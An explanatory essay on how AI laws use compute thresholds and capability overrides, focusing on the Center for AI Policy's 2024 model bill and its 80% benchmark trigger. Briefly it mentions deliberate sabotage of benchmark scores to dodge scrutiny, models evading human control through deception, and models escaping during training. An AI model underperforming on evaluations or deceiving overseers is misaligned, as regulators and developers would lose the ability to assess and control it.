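# Capability criteria that place AI models in a higher regulatory tier whatever their training compute

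## Why would a law that sorts AI models by computing power need a second test?

Several AI laws and bills sort AI models into concern tiers, which are classes based on how dangerous the models may be, and attach heavier duties to the higher tiers. Most of them separate the tiers with a compute threshold, a figure for the amount of calculation used to train a model. Some also include a capability override, a clause that moves a model below the threshold into the higher tier if tests, or the judgement of an authority, show that it can do dangerous things. The test in this clause is a capability criterion, which is based on what a model can do rather than what went into making it.

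A model's tier affects what the law requires of its developer. The EU's AI Act requires companies with models in its upper class to notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Model legislation drafted in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would require developers in a lower tier to register and run benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and developers in a higher tier to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or release. Other proposals add outside audits.

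### Counting operations

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as text passes through the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not the number per second. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at that speed.

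Outsiders can estimate the figure without seeing the machines. The usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for them only the active ones enter the sum.

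GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, according to the developer's report, *GLM-5* (2026). Training therefore takes about 6 × 40 billion, or 2.4 × 10^11, floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. Training on 30 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 420 trillion to reach 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. President Trump revoked that order on taking office, but American drafters have kept using the number.

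### Why drafters start from compute

Drafters like compute mainly because developers know it before training begins. A company works out how long a training run will last and what it will cost before booking tens of thousands of chips, so it can tell in advance whether its model will cross a compute threshold. A law can then impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. A capability test can't trigger those duties when training starts, because there is no trained model to test.

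Training compute is also easy to calculate and hard to dispute. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector could check a developer's figure without learning anything about the model's design or data. With a given architecture and training method, a developer can't easily lower the figure without weakening the model. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might, however, lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing its real abilities. Because training costs rise with compute, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 rental rates and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

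Training compute is linked to danger through a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, in a fairly regular way that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring new abilities, but much less regularly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. The last link, from ability to harm, depends on things outside the model, such as how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

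### Where compute and capability part

Better algorithms are the slowest and steadiest cause of drift between compute and capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better methods improve language models as much every nine months as a doubling of training compute would. If that rate held for three years, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, a sixteenth as much. A model that would once have reached the top tier of a law with a 10^26 threshold would then fall below even the European one, without its developer trying to evade either.

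After training, a model can also do better without any change to its parameters if whoever runs it lets it use more computation. It may reason at length before answering, or attempt a task many times and keep the best result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model whose training stayed below a legal threshold might therefore match one above it, given enough computation at the time of use. The essay also notes that returns diminish, and that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a hundred-thousandfold increase. But a legislature cannot easily fix the threshold by counting this computation too, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model.

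Falling prices make the problem worse. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Both figures describe the price of running models, which also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so neither can be used to estimate the fall in training compute. They do show that long computation at the time of use is quickly becoming affordable for people with small budgets.

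Distillation is a more direct way to build a strong model with a low compute count. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a small "student" to imitate it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a student built to run on a user's own device. For each token, its developers recorded the 256 highest scores that the larger Muse Spark gave to possible continuations, and for the first 95% of pre-training (the opening phase on general data) they trained the student only to match those scores. By the rule of thumb, this student, with 30 billion parameters, would need more than 55 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Distillation is one reason to expect small models to stay close behind large ones. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. *Technological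 Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes distillation as a possible way to stay under the European compute threshold, but adds that this may not keep a model out of the higher tier, because the Act has other criteria besides compute.

Post-training, the work that developers do on a model after pre-training, has probably done most since 2024 to weaken the link between training compute and capability. One form of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, is an example of what post-training can do. 雷峰网's *GLM-5.3 来了*, a report in the Chinese technology press, says that the underlying model had not changed from the previous version and credits the gains to post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at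 a computer's command line, up from 4.6 for the previous version.

Some of the new abilities were dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but other evidence is consistent with their finding. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from about half a year earlier. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that it successfully attacked recent versions of the Firefox browser using about $1,000 worth of computing. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run the model.

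GLM-5.3's training compute is almost certainly below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and may well be below the European threshold of 10^25. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), in a table of rival models, lists GLM-5.2 with 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, the same as GLM-5. If GLM-5.3 kept that base, then by the earlier arithmetic it would need 42 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Developers of open models have usually reported training sets in the tens of trillions of tokens. The European comparison is less certain because this estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, while the EU counts all computation meant to improve a model before release.

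Training compute is also a poor guide to the capabilities of specialised models, because they need so little of it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used very little compared with a leading language model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers modified to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. That helps, but an inspector may find it hard to verify what share of the data was biological, and some worrying models may need so little compute that no workable threshold would catch them.

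### Two ways of getting it wrong

A compute threshold can put a dangerous model in a low tier and a harmless one in a high tier. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model Meta released in 2024, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it above the European threshold. GLM-5.3, another open model, may fall below that threshold, yet it is more dangerous to computer networks. According to Fasano and colleagues, no model could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish before the spring of 2026, so Llama 3.1 405B could not.

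Both errors grow if the threshold stays fixed. As training compute increases, more ordinary models cross it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a pace that takes the frontier from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about seventeen months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Many of the 165 will be unremarkable by then, but each will still create paperwork for its developer and work for the regulator. Meanwhile, better methods allow developers to train increasingly capable models without reaching the threshold.

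A capability override can move a dangerous model into the higher tier, but it cannot move a harmless model out of that tier. The developer of a harmless model trained with a lot of compute would need a different remedy, such as a higher threshold or a right to show that the model poses little risk. An override can still help indirectly by making it safer to raise the threshold. Raising the threshold exempts some dangerous models along with the harmless ones, and an override can put those dangerous models back in the higher tier.

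### The dispute over compute as a filter

In the main critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Hooker called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker listed small models that beat large ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. At the time no deployed model met the American threshold, so the thresholds rested on predictions about what future models could do, and Hooker argued that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker recommended adjusting the threshold each year to the distribution of new models, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

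Heim and Koessler replied in a version of their paper from the same year. They accept much of the evidence but dispute what follows from it. They argue that a threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look, not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. A regulator needs a measure for this first sorting that is available early and costs little. Capability tests meet neither condition, so they come second, applied to the models that the threshold has caught. The Institute for Law & AI takes much the same position, as does *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which gives ease of use as the main reason the law relies on compute.

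Later events have particularly supported Hooker's warning that computation at the time of use could change a model's risk without changing its training compute. Two months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which rely on such computation. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores on its capabilities index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They had also advised counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added around 1% to the total, but that advice is harder to defend given what post-training did for GLM-5.3.

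Scale still matters, however. Compute at the frontier has kept rising, and open models, though efficient, still reach dangerous abilities some months after closed ones. A compute threshold therefore still seems a reasonable way to identify the developers likely to reach those abilities first. It is much worse at identifying developers who follow with cheaper models and perhaps fewer safeguards.

The defenders' argument for the compute filter leaves a gap. If capability tests apply only to models that have crossed the compute line, no one is obliged to test a model below it, however capable it is. Heim and Koessler allow that regulators might combine compute with capability evaluations "to ensure catching the most capable models", and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* goes further, suggesting that evaluations could serve as an alternative route into regulation. This route,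 the capability override, keeps the compute line for the models it catches early and lets the law cover others once someone has found out what they can do.

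## How did the Center for AI Policy's model bill move a model up a tier?

The Center for AI Policy wrote a detailed capability override into its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a complete model bill that any member of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. The center's *Release* (2024) announced it on April 9 of that year. The bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with power to grant or refuse permits for the most worrying models. A forum post from the week of the launch, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a Politico Pro report that the draft had no congressional sponsors. No member of Congress ever introduced it.

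This account of the bill's clauses relies on *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section reading by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI policy. Mowshowitz quotes the definitions of the three lower tiers and paraphrases most of the rest.

### The single line of 2023

When the Center for AI Policy launched in 2023, its first draft had only two tiers, models that needed a government licence and models that did not. It proposed a federal authority to license "frontier AI", defined as any model that met at least one of several criteria. One was a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The others were based on inputs: the number of parameters, the cost of training, and whether the developer had used more than a trillion tokens of training data.

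Thomas Larsen, then the Center's executive director, explained the 70% figure in replies to critics. Meta's Llama 2, the best open model of the time, scored 68.9%, and Larsen saw little point in regulating anything weaker because anyone who wanted such a model could use Llama 2. He thought models above that level might plausibly serve as the starting point for something dangerous. The figure was therefore based on how good open models were in the summer of 2023. Larsen did not claim that it measured danger, and he thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the agency to have a definition wide enough to cover any model that might.

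The critics thought this far too broad. One wrote that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had already scored above 70%, and that careful prompting had just raised GPT-4's score to 89%. Another searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "Llama-2", got 3,276 results, and concluded that the government would have to review every one. Larsen conceded several points. He said the Center would exempt existing open models, drop the criterion on training data, and offer a fast track for models that met the definition but were clearly harmless. It also planned to replace the single threshold with tiers, and developers in the lower tiers would have to report on their models but would not need a licence.

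One critic suggested setting the trigger as a percentage of the best current score, so that it would rise as the field advanced. The 2024 bill has no such formula, but its definition of a high-concern system refers to the frontier.

### Four tiers, one compute line

Section 3(u) of the 2024 bill sets out the tiers.

| Tier | Which systems belong to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern (Tier 1) | Systems with no capability likely to pose a major security risk; initially, those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
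| Medium-concern (Tier 2) | Systems with a small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, those trained with at least 10^24 FLOP that meet no higher tier's criteria | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High-concern (Tier 3) | Systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high-concern | Left to the agency | Left to the agency |

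Compute sets only the lowest of these boundaries, at 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the one in Executive Order 14110. If cost rises in proportion to compute, Heim and Koessler's estimates put a final training run of that size at about $700,000. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the threshold. GLM-5 would exceed the threshold after about 4 trillion tokens. Mowshowitz thought that the threshold should have been higher.

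The bill's definition of medium concern includes examples of the dangers. If a medium-concern system turned out somewhat more powerful than expected, or less well controlled, it might speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous artificial agents. A system is of high concern if it already has such a capability.

A system with no known dangerous capability can also be high-concern if it is "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The bill's reason is that such systems pose threats "not yet fully understood". This makes some sense, since nobody can list in advance everything the best model will be able to do. But an agency would need a way to measure distance from the frontier, and the definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't include one. By Barry's comparison, GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind the best closed models on cyber capabilities, and lawyers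 could dispute whether that is "very near".

The override comes at the end of the medium-concern definition, which covers a system above 10^24 FLOP only if "it does not meet the criteria for any higher tier". A model just above that threshold can therefore be high-concern if it meets the high-concern criteria, while extra compute alone never moves a model from medium to high concern.

The bill's wording is less clear for systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. It initially deems all of them low-concern, with no exception for systems that meet a higher tier's criteria. A small model that designs toxic molecules well would therefore be low-concern by its compute and high-concern by its abilities. A court might favour either reading, but the question would seldom reach court, because the duty to test starts at the medium tier and nobody has to find out what a low-concern model can do. A modified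 drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn could easily meet the high-concern criteria without anyone being required to test it.

### From registration to the 80% rule

Under section 7, anyone who trains a medium-concern system must first register a training plan with the agency. The plan must include the developer's name, the maximum compute, the system's purpose, the place of training (including any cloud service), and the system's final scores on benchmarks that the agency selects. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for final scores before training starts, but the requirement makes more sense if the scores are forecasts. Elsewhere the bill gives permit applicants credit for a demonstrated ability to predict capabilities, and the agency could check a developer's registered predictions against the results.

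The developer must then test the system every month. If the system reaches 80% on any benchmark listed in section 3(v)(3)(a)(ii), it becomes high-concern, and the developer must report the result and stop training. Work on the system can continue only with permits.

The developer runs the test, and the score moves the model up a tier without an official having to decide anything. That makes the rule quick and predictable, but it treats a benchmark score as though it were the dangerous capability in the definition. Whether this is fair depends entirely on which benchmarks are on the list, and Mowshowitz does not name them. A score of 80% on a broad knowledge exam like MMLU shows that a model is well informed, but a well-informed model may not be able to help with a bioweapon. On a hard test of practical skill, a model might become dangerous well before it reaches 80%. GLM-5.3, which can build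 complete cyberattacks, scored only 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

The general definition of high concern could cover a dangerous model that the listed scores missed. GLM-5.3 almost certainly took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so under the bill the developer of a similar model would have had to register and test it. Even if every listed score had stayed below 80%, the model's ability to attack computer networks would have met the definition. But someone would have had to notice that ability, and the monthly tests might not have revealed it.

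This arrangement resembles Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute to select which models to test, but the Center set the compute filter much lower than other drafters did. The lower filter catches most of the significant models that a high one would miss, since few significant language models are now trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. It would also require many unremarkable developers to file plans and run tests every month.

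A large training run can progress a long way in a month. A cluster of A100 chips big enough to reach the European threshold in a week would pass the bill's compute threshold within a day. Even at half speed, it would reach the European threshold before the first monthly test was due. Testing at fixed steps of compute, such as every doubling, would have suited the purpose better than testing monthly.

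Models can also gain abilities after training, through better prompts or longer computation. According to Mowshowitz's summary, medium-concern systems would be "checked monthly for capability gains", and these could well include models that have finished training. Stopping training would not affect a model that customers already use, but the high tier's separate permits for holding the weights and for deployment could.

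### What the high tier would cost a developer

Section 8 requires separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment. A hardware permit covers a specific collection of machines, and a training permit covers a specific system with the features the developer declared. A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a defined set of users. A substantial change to any of these requires a new application.

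The agency would score applications against rubrics. The rubrics for training cover the maximum capabilities the developer intends, why those are safe, and a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop during training. The developer would also need precautions against the model escaping during training and a plan for responding to results that depart from the prediction, with measures up to a full halt. For deployment, the agency would look for evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended. It would also look for plans to monitor the system and shut it down, and an assessment of whether the system could help make weapons or spread by itself. The agency could require outside audits or insurance.

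Mowshowitz liked most of the items but disliked the scoring, because a company could spend heavily on a model, collect as many points as possible, and still not know what total would be enough. He would have turned more of the rubrics into fixed requirements.

This uncertainty matters most for a developer whose model crosses 80% unexpectedly. The developer has to stop training while the agency considers the application, for which the bill allows 60 days, and must leave its chips idle or use them for other work. A developer who expected to reach 80% would do better to seek a training permit before starting. The monthly test would then mainly catch models that cross 80% unexpectedly, which are arguably the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

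A developer who had planned to publish a model's weights might have to abandon the plan if the model were classed as high-concern. Nobody can monitor or shut down a model that thousands of people have copied, and users can remove its safety training. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations in the deployment rubrics and argued that an open-weight model must fail five of them. But Section 8(k) requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and rules out automatic decisions either way. Mowshowitz found this incoherent, since on the bill's own premises a high-concern model with open weights is about as risky as a model can be.

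### The penalty for a low score

If a high benchmark score halts training, developers have a reason to want a low one. To deter this, Section 15(c) of the bill makes it a misdemeanour to deliberately sabotage a benchmark score to attract less regulatory scrutiny. The penalty is six months to a year in prison plus fines.

Mowshowitz thought that giving a false score should be a felony, as a form of lying to the regulator and perhaps a worse one than a false statement on an application. The bill makes knowingly false statements on an application a felony, and its felonies carry 10 to 25 years in prison. Because the score decides whether the developer has to apply at all, it is hard to see why the bill should treat a false score so much less seriously.

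A prosecutor would also have to show that the developer meant to lower the score. A company that ran each test once, with a plain prompt and no tools, might get a low score honestly, or at least without anyone being able to prove dishonesty. The critic who cited GPT-4's 89% on MMLU had pointed out in 2023 that scores depend on prompting. Mowshowitz's account of section 7 includes no standard for how hard the developer must try to get a high score.

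The penalties for ignoring the permit system have a similar flaw. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour, but applying for a permit, being turned down and training anyway is a felony. A developer whose model had just reached 80% and who was determined to continue would therefore face a lighter sentence by never applying. Mowshowitz remarked on this bad incentive, which a later draft could easily correct.

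### The tier without a definition

The bill also has a tier above high concern, for "extremely high-concern" systems. Section 9 gives the agency 12 months from the bill's passage to define this tier and 30 months to set the conditions for deploying a system in it. No model could enter the tier until the agency had defined it, whatever the model's abilities. A model might then belong to the tier for a year and a half before the agency set the conditions for its release.

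The bill does list what the agency must take into account:

- whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe;
- whether mathematical proofs show that it is robustly aligned;
- whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction;
- whether it is inherently unable to replicate on its own;
- whether it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security.

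Mowshowitz answered "no" to all five questions for any system that deserved the label, though he allowed that future research on proofs and safer architectures might change some answers. A system that could do none of the things in the last three questions would hardly be of extreme concern, so one that passed would probably have been in the wrong tier. Section 9 would then in effect ban deployment until somebody found a new way to make such systems safe. Mowshowitz approved of the ban but objected to the missing definition, because the agency could set the threshold low enough to stop useful models or too high to stop any. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in the top levels of their own safety frameworks.

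### Who could move the lines

By September 1 each year, the head of the agency would review the bill's initial thresholds for high concern and correct any that were not adequate. Mowshowitz noticed that the agency would have no duty to relax a threshold that had become stricter than necessary, because it could still be "adequate". This is a weakness in a rule built on benchmark scores, because ordinary models soon reach scores that were once remarkable.

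Section 6 also made it hard to overturn a rule that tightened a definition. A court could set the rule aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The agency could skip the usual waiting period before a rule takes effect if it found that delay would be dangerous.

One odd provision defines when the agency could replace a rule that Congress had rejected. Federal law bars an agency from reissuing a rule in "substantially the same" form after Congress disapproves it. Under the bill, a new rule would count as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If the agency lowered the benchmark line from 80% to 60% and Congress rejected that rule, the agency could issue another with the line at 72%, or even 48%, and Congress would have to disapprove the new rule separately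 to block it.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his career and singled out this section. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the whole permit scheme as an unconstitutional prior restraint. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about the 20% clause and wanted it removed, but defended the wide grant of power around it, arguing that if AI turned dangerous quickly, Congress could not pass a new law each time a definition went out of date. The Center has defended its model legislation on similar grounds, saying that a technical definition written today may be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five.

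That argument supports a power to change the thresholds, but it doesn't explain why tightening them should be so much easier than loosening them. The bill could have required the same review in both directions and lost little of its speed. Jules Robins, whom Mowshowitz quotes as the only other person to accept an invitation to read the bill, welcomed it and had nearly the opposite worry from Chilson's. Much of the bill would work only if the agency's top officials fully supported its purpose, and Robins thought some of its checks on cautious officials were too strong.

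### Narrow models with broad abilities

The bill also spares harmless models most of the burden of the high tier. Section 8(d) offers a fast-track form of less than two pages to developers of certain kinds of system, including self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Larsen had promised this exemption in 2023, and it partly addresses the complaint that thresholds cover expensive but harmless models.

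Robins saw "a potentially huge hole" in the way the bill sorts models into tiers. A developer may build a model for a narrow purpose and end up with a broadly capable one, because broad understanding is often the best way to achieve the narrow goal. Robins's example was a model that predicts supply and demand, which might have to forecast events across the whole world to do its job really well. Robins did not mention the fast track, but economic forecasting is on its list, so the developer of such a model might need to file only the short form.

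Mowshowitz had noticed the problem too, and was unsure how much relief from the rules a developer could gain by it. The essay's more basic complaint is that the fast track depends on a system's purpose, which is a poor guide to what the system can do. Mowshowitz would have given the short form to developers who could show that their work created no new danger. Because the bill can raise a model's tier based on its capabilities but grants the fast track based on its purpose, a model like Robins's could qualify for both. The simplest fix would be to close the fast track to any system that has reached 80% on a listed benchmark.

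### Other advocates' designs

The Center for AI Policy linked its model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), to "Line of Effort 4" of the action plan that the consultancy Gladstone AI published that spring. Gladstone's plan, which also sorts models into tiers, drew on talks with more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. The Center said it did not agree with every suggestion in the plan.

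In its June 2024 response to a Senate roadmap on AI, the Future of Life Institute asked for the same principle without the bill's detailed procedures. It wanted several thresholds, including training compute, each "independently sufficient" to bring a system under additional scrutiny. That would have covered the small but dangerous models that the Center's bill deems low-concern, provided that someone was required to test them.

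ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, proposes a stricter rule in its licensing brief, which bans certain capabilities even in models below its thresholds. Such a ban does not need tiers, since no permit could make the model lawful. But as with every capability rule, someone must first discover that the model has the relevant ability.

The Center seems to have moved away from capability triggers. Its Responsible AI Act of 2025, announced that April (Center for AI Policy, 2025), exempts developers who make narrow systems or spend less than $1 billion on training. Other developers would need independent auditors to certify their safeguards before a federal office could grant a deployment permit. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum that safety requires.

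The announcement does not mention tiers, benchmark scores or monthly tests. A press release may leave out a secondary criterion, and the bill's definition of a frontier model has several parts, including a figure of 10^26 FLOP in some cases. But a capability test could add little if the spending exemption applies first. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, $1 billion would pay for about fourteen final training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and GLM-5.3 almost certainly used less compute than one such run.

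The 2025 bill does let the agency revise its technical thresholds, including the definition of a "high-compute AI developer", as algorithms improve. That is a clumsy substitute for an override. To reach one dangerous model from a developer with a small budget, the agency would have to lower the threshold for everybody, which would also cover many developers whose models were harmless. It would also have to make a new rule first, whereas under the 2024 bill the developer's own test result would have moved the model up a tier at once.

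## In what forms can a capability criterion be written into a statute?

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill used benchmark scores and a description of dangerous abilities. Other drafters have written criteria that compare a model with a reference model or with the best models at the time, ask whether it was derived from a model the law already covers, or give an authority a list of factors to weigh. The forms differ most in what a developer must find out to know which duties apply.

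Each of these forms uses a proxy for danger, something easier to observe that tends to go with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, so that the rule covers too much, too little or both. The paper says many rules still need proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though it forbids some safe driving and allows some unsafe driving. But rules about new technology depend on guesses about how it will develop, and the paper describes several that turned out badly.

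Ferret is an invented model that can serve as a test case. Its developer finished it in December 2026. It has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 28 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the European compute threshold and a twentieth of the usual American one. The developer distilled Ferret from a larger model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Ferret finds flaws in software nearly as well as the best models on the market but is average at everything else.

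### A score on a named test

The Center's 2023 draft set the threshold at 70% on MMLU, and its 2024 bill set it at 80% on any of several listed benchmarks. To comply, a developer needs to know the test, the threshold and the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets and whether it may use tools. If the law doesn't specify the conditions, two honest developers can run the same test on the same model and get results that put it in different tiers.

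Ferret would easily pass 70% on MMLU, so it would have needed a licence under the first draft regardless of its skill with software flaws, as would nearly every other model of 2026. Under the 80% rule, Ferret's tier depends on which tests the agency lists. It would probably move to the higher tier if the list included a good test of finding software flaws, but might not if the list consisted of hard general exams.

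A legislature that names a test in a statute assumes that the test will keep measuring what matters. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a similar assumption in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote expecting that digital tape recorders would soon be in every home. The act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive, so when music companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the act did not apply. The act's detailed royalty scheme was obsolete within six years. In its 2025 response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which dealt with frontier AI models, the Institute for Law & AI warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to go out of date.

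### A description of the harm

President Biden's order of 2023 described the harm instead of naming a test. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or that users could easily alter until it did. It gives three examples:

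- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

Safeguards don't take a model out of the definition. A model that refuses dangerous requests still meets the definition if it could fulfil them without its safety training.

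To apply this criterion, a developer has to know how well the model performs dangerous tasks, how high a "high level" is, and what someone else could make the model able to do with a little extra training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can answer these questions with as much certainty as they can measure training compute.

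Ferret probably fits the definition. Its developer could object that the order's example involves both finding and exploiting flaws, while Ferret only finds them. The government could answer that users might easily modify it to do both. The definition also sets conditions on inputs, including "at least tens of billions of parameters". Ferret has 30 billion, but a version with 8 billion and the same skill would fall outside the definition.

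Even so, Ferret's developer would not have had to report anything. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce was to set technical conditions for the reporting duty, guided by the description of the harm. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied only to models above the order's compute thresholds.

A broad description can also cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined them as vehicles that use artificial intelligence and sensors to drive without a human's active intervention. Critics noticed that this definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower one. The order's wording could also cover many coding models that help programmers find their own mistakes. But vague wording is hard to evade. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes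 that broad standards discourage people from inventing edge cases but give little guidance to those who act in good faith.

### Performance equal to a reference model

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, compared a model's performance with that of models trained on a specified amount of compute. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model likely to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks". The version that the Senate passed in May 2024 tied the comparison to models trained in 2024. It covered a model if its training compute was so large that, on benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance, it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations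 that year.

Because the clause used 2024 as its reference date, it would have kept up with better training methods without amendment. As methods improve, a developer needs less compute to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so the effective threshold falls. If efficiency doubles every nine months (the estimate used earlier), about 10^25 FLOP would have been enough by the end of 2026, and 5 × 10^24 by the autumn of 2027. Ferret would be slightly below the threshold, but a model trained with the same compute a year later would be above it.

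That is only an average trend, and distillation may have made Ferret better than its compute suggests. Its developer would have to compare it with a 2024 reference model, but no model that large was known outside the laboratories when the Senate passed the bill. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. A developer would have had to estimate how a larger model would have scored, choose the benchmarks, and decide how close a score counts as "similar". Even if Ferret matched the reference model, the bill required the performance to come from a "sufficiently large" quantity of compute, and the developer could argue that Ferret's came from its teacher instead. Ferret's skill with software flaws would hardly count, since the comparison was of general performance.

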